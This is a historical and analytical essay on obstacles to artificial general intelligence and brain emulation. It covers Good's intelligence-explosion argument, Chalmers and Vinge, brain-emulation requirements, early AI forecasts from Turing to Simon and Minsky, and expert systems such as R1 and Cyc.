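# Obstacles to artificial general intelligence and brain emulation, and the forecasts that underestimated them

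## What a singularity would require

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by machines that exceed human intelligence, advances too fast for people to follow or control. The idea combines two claims that people often conflate. The first is that somebody will build a machine more intelligent than any person. The second is that such a machine would set off a rapid series of further improvements, because designing machines is itself a task that requires intelligence. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

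### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the claim about runaway improvement its standard form. His argument goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again.
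4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Later quotations sometimes omit this condition. He also guessed that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

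The argument depends most on step 3. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument with explicit premises and found that it needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting value, and a hundredfold gain takes about 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started, so there is no explosion even though each machine still designs a better one.

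Chalmers thought diminishing returns was perhaps the most serious objection of this kind, but he was inclined to reject it. He argued that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small on any wide scale, yet Turing's designs led to the computer. This anecdote about one man in a young field doesn't show how returns change once the easy designs have been found.

Chalmers also distinguished intelligence from speed. Suppose processor speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the newest processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. Physical limits would stop the series at some point. But this loop doesn't require the designers to become more intelligent, and Good's loop can likewise run without faster processors.

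Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, used the word "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for the change that follows when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote that beyond that point "our models must be discarded". People can run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can try them out in the world, and Vinge expected superhuman minds to have the same kind of advantage over people. John von Neumann had spoken of a singularity in the 1950s, apparently meaning accelerating progress in general. Vinge thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence, because without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

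The looser meaning is easier to satisfy, so whether a forecast has come true may depend on which meaning is used. People who disagree about whether the feedback loop has already begun are sometimes disagreeing about the definition.

### Artificial general intelligence

Vinge listed several ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Forecasts have mostly relied on copying a brain or building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly every intellectual task a person can. Forecasters differ on exactly what counts as AGI.

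What AGI requires depends on how it is built. Programmers can write the system by hand if someone can state the rules and knowledge that thinking requires. They can instead write a learning algorithm, which doesn't require anyone to state the rules but does need enough computing power and suitable examples or a suitable environment to learn from. Or they can evolve programs through variation and selection, which requires a test of which variants are better. Chalmers doubted that hand-written programs would succeed but did not rule out the other two methods. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought its designers would have to understand more about the brain, about thought, or both.

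The AGI route has no agreed measure of how much work remains. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute counted this as a point in favour of copying a brain. They wrote that the project is formidable but that its goal looks well defined.

### Whole-brain emulation

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail.

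A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells. When its combined input is strong enough, it typically sends out a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change as an animal learns. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or in one region of it, and the synapses that connect them.

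Researchers work up through a series of animals whose nervous systems differ enormously in size:

| Animal | Neurons (approximate beyond the worm) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | – |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 460 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200 |

Each step up in brain size is a factor of several hundred or more, so a method that can barely handle a fly brain is far from able to handle a mouse brain.

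Bostrom described brain emulation for general readers in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would extract the map of connections. Programmers would combine the map with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large enough computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

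Finding out how each type of neuron behaves takes a good deal of work. A map can show that one neuron connects to another without showing how strongly the first excites the second, or whether it excites it at all. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the job of emulating a brain into three capabilities.

The first is recording the activity of neurons in a living animal. Recordings provide information that a map lacks, such as firing rates and spike timing. Modellers use them to fit parameters, which means setting a model's unknown numbers, such as synaptic strengths, so that its behaviour matches measurements. They can also hold some recordings back and check the finished model against them.

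The next requirement is a map of the brain's structure. Mapping at the resolution of single synapses is destructive and is done on dead tissue. Fixed tissue does not move, so a laboratory can take as long to map it as its budget allows. Recording from a living brain does not allow that much time, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to lag behind mapping in large brains for the foreseeable future.

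The last is a working model that runs, preferably inside a real or simulated body, so that it receives sights and sounds and its outputs move something. When the model behaves differently from the animal, the mismatch can point to missing data or a bad modelling choice.

Nobody knows how much detail the model needs. It may need only synapses and spikes, or it may also need hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and the chemistry inside each synapse. The term "whole brain" has no standard meaning either. Zanichelli and colleagues apply it only to models that include at least 90% of a brain's neurons.

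### Simulation and emulation

A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that cause them, while an emulation produces the outputs by the same internal processes as the original. Although the two words mean much the same thing in ordinary speech, the difference here determines what counts as success.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a strict version. Let *x* be the state of a system at some moment, *f* the rule that turns the present state and the present input into the next state, and *g* the rule that turns the state into an output:

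*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model with rules *F* and *G* simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from how the states are labelled. A real brain is noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track it exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

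Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it. A great many different brains could have produced the same pages, so the diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the diarist's brain.

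A simulation could still be useful for a singularity. Chalmers deliberately measures intelligence by behaviour alone in his argument, so a program that does everything a good AI researcher does would be enough, whatever goes on inside it. The distinction between a simulation and a copy matters when somebody claims to have copied a brain, because a large network of simplified neurons can have as many parts as a mouse brain without being a copy of any mouse's brain.

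### How a forecast goes wrong

The simplest reason a forecast comes too early is that the task is harder than the forecaster thought. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult. The pioneers of each method made optimistic predictions, and a period of disappointment followed. He added that many of the predictions were not obviously unreasonable when people made them. This makes the record more troubling, because sound judgment at the time did not prevent the errors.

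A forecaster may also predict a milestone correctly but be wrong about what it will make possible. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that a complete scan of a brain, even with a full inventory of its parts, is not yet an emulation. A laboratory could finish a connectome on schedule and still have no working emulation. Similarly, an AI program can pass a profession's qualifying exam and still be unable to do the job.

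Another mistake is to treat a trend in one input as progress on the whole problem. Vinge based his dates, 2005 to 2030, largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, even though he expected the software to involve "lots of false starts" and inferred that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. Chalmers objected that the real bottleneck was software, and that nobody in 2010 had come close to finding the right algorithms.

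Forecasters keep using curves of this sort because processors improve steadily. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that processors have a mass market, which pays for that improvement, whereas hardly anyone outside the field pays for machines that identify synapses automatically. They judged such specialised technologies the hardest to forecast and the most in need of support. The input that is easiest to forecast therefore tends to be the least likely to delay the project.

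The opposite error is to expect a task to be harder than it is. This error is harder to catch than a missed deadline, because a claim that machines will never do something is refuted only when a machine does it. People can make this error by judging a task by current methods, or by insisting on a step that turns out to be unnecessary.

### When an obstacle matters

Each route to a singularity takes as long as its slowest indispensable part, and the quickest route sets the date. Forecasters who watch a fast-moving part will therefore tend to predict a date that is too early, while those who watch a blocked route will tend to predict one that is too late. An obstacle delays a singularity only if it blocks every route that would otherwise have got there sooner.

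The common objection that nobody understands how intelligence works is a serious one for anyone who wants to write an intelligent program by hand. It is a much smaller problem for emulation, which according to Sandberg and Bostrom needs accurate knowledge of the brain's parts and their local interactions, but rather little understanding of the whole. It doesn't obviously stop a learning algorithm either, since evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Sandberg and Bostrom also say that emulation depends on the assumption that the brain's workings can safely be summarised below some level of detail. If no such level exists, they accept that emulation is infeasible, but this would not stop machine learning.

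Other obstacles, such as insufficient computing power, affect more than one route. Vinge offered the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but he also admitted that most of them depended on better hardware, which means they could fail together. If each of two routes has a 50% chance of success by some date, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if the same factor decides both outcomes.

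Early diminishing returns would weaken the intelligence explosion whichever route produced the first machine. War, a shortage of energy or money, or a decision to stop would also weaken it, and Chalmers thought a lack of will or deliberate prevention was the most likely obstacle. He took less seriously the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that thought depends on quantum processes no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replied that if Penrose is right, engineers could in principle build devices that use the same processes.

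Chalmers observed that improving an emulation of a human brain makes it more faithful, not more intelligent. To get beyond the human level, its makers would have to alter the copy, or run many fast copies and set them to work on AI. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom expected that work on emulation would probably contribute to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude copy of a human mind.

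## The first forecasts of machine intelligence, 1950–1973

The first people to predict dates for machine intelligence were mostly mathematicians and computer scientists with direct experience of early electronic computers. Nearly all of their dates passed without the machines they had predicted. Some of their original forecasts were more careful than the versions people now quote.

### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

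The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a test he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the machine would not have to be indistinguishable from a person.

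Turing based his forecast partly on estimates of the brain's storage, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favored the low end and thought most of that storage held visual impressions, so he expected 10⁹ digits to be enough for the imitation game. Engineers could already build machines that stored about 10⁷ digits, with electronic parts that ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining task was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate could finish in fifty years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10⁹) if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it.

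The hardware forecast was good: ordinary home computers had a capacity of 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) by 2000. But the programs were far from ready. In American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a former judge of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest that began in 1991, recalled always being able to tell the programs from the people after a couple of questions.

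Five years after Turing's paper, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Their proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that learning and every other feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

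In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found the Dartmouth proposal careful and its confidence understandable, though it looks absurd now. The organisers had a record of building simple models of complicated problems and then improving them. Computers already did calculations that had required highly skilled people, and nobody had a solid reason to think that parsing an English sentence was much harder. The organisers wrongly assumed that because they could capture part of a concept in a formal model, they could capture all of it. Their computers also had very little memory. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, held 73,728 bits, so expecting intelligence from such a computer meant assuming that most of the brain's processing is unnecessary.

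### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had a working program, the Logic Theorist, that searched for proofs in mathematical logic. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It also found one proof more elegant than the original.

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a talk that Simon had given to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

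- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon added that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but gave no date. The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) include the rest of his evidence. One program had learned to tell a letter O from a letter A, another played a fair game of checkers, and others composed music or designed small electric motors. He warned his audience that there were still very few such examples.

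Herbert Simon's most quoted forecast comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that this sentence, usually quoted alone, reads differently in context. Simon went on to say that the division of labour between people and machines would follow comparative advantage. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, illustrates the principle with an office worker who is better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work. The worker may still do best to leave the secretarial work to the colleague, if the lead in management is larger. Simon expected people to keep work that called for flexible problem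 solving, movement over rough ground or dealing with others face to face.

Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence, the survey term for machines that, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Muehlhauser seems right about the economics, since Simon clearly expected people to have jobs. But Simon doesn't withdraw his claim about what machines would be able to do, and by 1980 no machine could do every kind of work that a person can. Langlois judges the essay by how it expected people and machines to share work, and thinks it has held up remarkably well.

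I. J. Good gave several different dates for his ultraintelligent machine. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989), if it came within a century at all. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he estimated a date of 1978 and a cost of $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

Good reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People could educate the baby Newton machine and ask it to design a better one. Good accepted that machines might hit a ceiling and prove "merely fantastically useful" for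 tasks such as retrieving information, but he thought there was probably no ceiling.

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, moved the date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. This central date was fifteen years later than the one in his first guess, made eleven years earlier.

Minsky was vaguer about timing. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By 1982, according to American Heritage, he was calling it one of the hardest problems scientists had ever taken on.

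A much more extreme forecast is still attributed to Minsky. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that Darrach wrote as if he had watched Shakey hurry from office to office, though nobody had demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

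Minsky's actual expectations in 1970 are less clear. He later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky citing that range is from 1981.

### The combinatorial explosion

Many of the early programs worked by search. The programmer specified a starting position, the legal steps and a goal, and the program tried sequences of steps until one reached the goal. If there are *b* choices at each step and the program looks *d* steps ahead, it has *b*ᵈ sequences to examine. Researchers called the rapid growth of this number a combinatorial explosion.

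A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A half-move is a move by one side, so a program that looks two half-moves ahead must consider 35 × 35 = 1,225 lines of play. The table assumes a computer that examines a million lines a second:

| Half-moves ahead | Lines of play | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
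| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 87 years |

Even a computer a thousand times faster would look less than two half-moves further ahead in the same time, because each additional pair of half-moves multiplies the work by 1,225.

Simon and Newell knew that exhaustive search was hopeless, so they relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out the promising steps and ignore the rest. But researchers tested their heuristics on small "toy" problems. A puzzle with three choices at each of six steps has only 729 possible sequences, so a program will solve it even if its heuristics are useless. A practical problem with thirty choices at each of twenty steps has about 3.5 × 10²⁹, and there the program depends entirely on its heuristics. Success on the first problem is therefore almost no evidence of success on the second. Researchers understandably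 took it for progress, because only the size of the problem differed.

By the mid-1970s many AI researchers had found the problems harder than they expected. Muehlhauser cites the computer designer Danny Hillis, who recalled that the AI laboratory at MIT was growing explosively when he first saw it in 1974. When he joined a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

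Chess programs can avoid much of this explosion with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. If it tries moves in the best possible order, it can search ten half-moves by examining about 105 million lines, which takes under two minutes at a million a second, instead of 87 years. No real program orders moves perfectly, but pruning still greatly reduces the number of lines to examine. IBM's Deep Blue combined pruning with special-purpose chips and examined around 200 million positions a second. It beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. At least one chess specialist saw the problem at the time. He recalled on Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page that he laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

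Simon got the milestone right apart from its date, but the delay matters less than the fact that the win didn't bring the general intelligence it was supposed to signal. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the early researchers believed that whoever captured the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. After the match, American Heritage reports, most people concluded that the game could be reduced to a mass of calculation.

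### Translation, neural networks and the Lighthill report

Early forecasts for machine translation were also too optimistic, and more public money was at stake. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the researchers had chosen sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

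A larger vocabulary brings more ambiguity. If each of ten words in a sentence has three possible meanings, the sentence has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of meanings, and grammar rules out only some of them. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "the box was in the pen", from a story about a child who finds the toy box he has been looking for. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box doesn't fit in a writing pen. A translation program needs that knowledge too, and nobody knew how to give a computer all the knowledge of this kind that a reader has. Shannon similarly wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of the meaning of the text, and he called this next step "a rather formidable one".

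In 1966 the US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government then cancelled its funding for academic work on translation.

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns to classify its inputs. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that no choice of weights lets such a network make certain simple classifications.

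The best-known case is answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. The weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the threshold is *t*.

1. When both inputs are off, the sum is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0.
2. When only one input is on, the answer must be "yes", so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*.
3. Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*.
4. So the network also answers "yes" when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

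Minsky and Papert also proved broader results. If each detector that feeds the sum looks at only a limited number of points in a picture, no perceptron can tell whether a figure is all in one piece in pictures of every size.

An extra layer of units solves the simple case, because one unit can detect that both inputs are on and cancel the "yes". Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not lead far, but had no proof. Researchers also had no well-known way to train such networks. Funding for neural networks then fell to almost nothing, according to the textbook history that Muehlhauser cites. The pessimists overreached, because the theorems, though correct, didn't cover the networks with more layers, which lost support along with the simple ones.

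The British government asked for an assessment of the whole field of AI research, which James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, wrote for the Science Research Council. The council published it in 1973. Lighthill saw value in automating particular industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He criticized the work meant to connect the two, mainly on robots and general-purpose problem solvers, where he thought the results had fallen far short of the promises. A main reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion, which made methods that worked in a small artificial world fail when researchers enlarged it. The government used the report to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

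Historians often date the first "AI winter" from about this time, though they disagree about how severe it was. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson considered the decade from 1975 a boom because of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow field.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had reached a harsher verdict than Lighthill's eight years earlier, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

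Dreyfus argued that people and programs solve problems differently. A good chess player first notices that one part of the board looks weak, and only then counts out moves. Dreyfus thought that this noticing depends on a background awareness that doesn't consist of explicit rules. Likewise, he argued, a listener uses context to understand an ambiguous sentence without running through its possible meanings. On this account, programs ran into the combinatorial explosion because they lacked the ability that lets people avoid it.

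Dreyfus also saw a pattern in the field's history, in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment. The mistake behind the grand claims became known as the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. It is the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent one. Someone who climbs a hill is closer to the sky, but has no reason to think that further climbing will reach it. Under this argument, a project may still succeed, but its early success isn't evidence that it will, unless there is some independent reason to think that the same method can produce an intelligent system.

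Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus was right on many points, often for the right reasons. As he expected, the optimism of 1965 faded, programmers struggled with ambiguity and context, and strong chess programs were a long way off, though an MIT program beat him at chess in 1967.

He took his argument too far. He suggested that computers might be near their limits, concluded that nothing could be done "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and looked to non-digital machines for long-term progress. Armstrong and colleagues counter that by 2014 digital computers could beat every human chess player, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

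Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus by arguing that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the hand-written symbolic programs of the time. Read that way, his argument is much easier to defend, because it doesn't apply to programs that learn from examples. But Dreyfus recommended different machines, when he could have recommended different programs if he had objected only to the symbolic ones.

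It is harder to say whether anyone should have believed Dreyfus in 1965. Muehlhauser tentatively thinks he would have found the report compelling if he had read it then. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing who contradicted the field's leading experts, and that most outsiders who do this are wrong.

### What other researchers expected

Not everyone agreed with Simon, Good and Minsky. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computers was "static". Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read print faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

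Shannon took part in the same discussion. He had helped to organise Dartmouth, but his views were closer to Pierce's than to Minsky's. He thought that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job, and that such a machine would be very hard to invent. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group expected machines to do little military thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners until machines could think on their own, and wrote that this period might last 10 years or 500.

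Few such cautious remarks appeared in print. Most early publications on AI gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

In 1972, Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, conducted the first survey, of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. Michie apparently did not ask how confident they were. The survey also came after the ALPAC report and *Perceptrons*, so the same people might have given earlier dates in 1960. The first group's deadline passed in 1992 and the second's in 2022, and by neither date could a machine match an adult's full range of mental abilities.

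## Common sense, perception and expert systems, 1974–1993

After the disappointments of the early 1970s, many AI researchers stopped trying to build general problem solvers and turned to expert systems, which applied if-then rules to one narrow job each. Some of these programs saved their owners a lot of money, but they lacked the huge amount of everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. Meanwhile, roboticists were finding out how hard it is to make a machine see and move.

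### How an expert system works

The best-known commercial expert system was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC later renamed it XCON. The company let customers choose their components individually, so most orders were unique, and many lacked a part the computer needed. R1 added the missing parts and drew diagrams showing where everything went.

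An expert system like R1 has a set of rules, a working memory that holds the facts of the current case, and an interpreter. On each cycle the interpreter finds the rules whose conditions match the working memory, picks one and carries out its actions. Those actions change the working memory, so different rules may match on the next cycle. Here are three rules in R1's style, much simplified:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
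2. If a controller has no place and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no place and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet that is already full. Only rule 1 matches, so the program adds a controller. Rule 3 then matches because there is no free slot for the controller, so the program adds another cabinet. The new cabinet has a free slot, so rule 2 matches and the program puts the controller there. No more rules match, and the order is complete.

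This method avoided nearly all the search that had defeated earlier programs. McDermott (1980) reported in *R1* that an average order had 90 components and took about a thousand steps, with around three rules applicable at each step. A blind search would have something like 3¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences to try, a number with 478 digits. R1 could usually go straight to an answer because its rules were specific enough that any step they allowed was part of a correct configuration. It had to try alternatives in only one subtask.

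In late 1979, six experts checked R1's work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the saving at $25 million a year. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes puts it at $40 million.

### The second wave of optimism

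R1's success set off a boom. According to the same textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, counting robots, vision systems and specialised hardware as well as expert systems. But a participant in the expert-system software business, writing in Software Memories' *AI memories*, thinks that business never grew very large and that its vendors didn't prosper much.

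Muehlhauser concludes that the people who were excited about expert systems mostly didn't expect human-level AI to follow, and that the hype was about useful commercial products. A search for published forecasts of high-level machine intelligence found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems. The search was not exhaustive, but remarks from the time support the same conclusion. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank complained in 1984 that expert systems used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. In the same year, a panel of senior AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues what would happen if they oversold their work again.

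Japan's Fifth Generation project fits this reading less well. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced it in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The planners wanted machines that would hold conversations, translate and interpret pictures, using parallel hardware designed to perform 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second. In response, the British government restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report, and American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

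The New York Times reported in June 1992 that Japan had spent more than $400 million on its Fifth Generation computer project and was offering the software free to anyone. The engineers had built working parallel machines and an operating system for them, but not computers that could converse or understand pictures. Ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that few customers wanted special hardware for logic. Faster inference was also of limited use without knowledge to reason from.

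### Why the rules ran out

A rule-based program works only on the cases its rules cover. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper on a later attempt to solve this problem, gives the example of a program that diagnoses skin diseases. The program's rules don't include the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases, so it can't reject a question about a rusty car. John McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" in 1983 because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually gave no sign of having reached their limits.

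Adding more rules, the obvious remedy, was expensive even in a small field, as DEC found with R1. The first version had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recalls that he guessed from its mistakes that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, and the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. By 1984 it had 2,500. Polit wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system, since the rules go out of date whenever the products change. DEC eventually gave its maintainers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

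Researchers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Somebody had to interview the experts, turn what they said into rules, show them the program's mistakes and start again. R1 also benefited from luck. McDermott nearly began with an older line of DEC computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. He thought that if he had, DEC would probably never have adopted R1.

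Adding facts causes a further difficulty, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. Suppose a robot moves a red cup from a table to a shelf, and its program contains the rule that an object moved to a place is then in that place. It doesn't follow from this rule that the cup is still red or that the door is still shut. The programmer could add a statement for each fact that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 facts would require up to 100,000 such statements.

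It seems better to assume that nothing changes unless a rule specifies the change, but the programmer must then anticipate indirect effects, such as coffee moving with the cup that holds it. In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter showed how to write one compact rule for each fact, listing everything that can change it. This works well when the list is complete, but nobody has a complete list for an ordinary kitchen, so the practical problem is still one of common sense.

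### Cyc

Douglas Lenat decided that somebody would have to write common sense down, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project at MCC, a consortium formed in response to Japanese competition. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to spend the next decade building a large store of facts about the world, along with the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume readers already have, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

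They expected the work to get easier as the system grew. In a system with only a few hundred entries, a new entry rarely resembles an existing one, so someone has to write it from scratch. In a large system, a person could copy a similar entry and edit it, and the software could do some of the editing by analogy. For instance, if the system already had an analogy between medicine and warfare, it could turn a rule about infiltrating an enemy into a suggestion about treating an infection.

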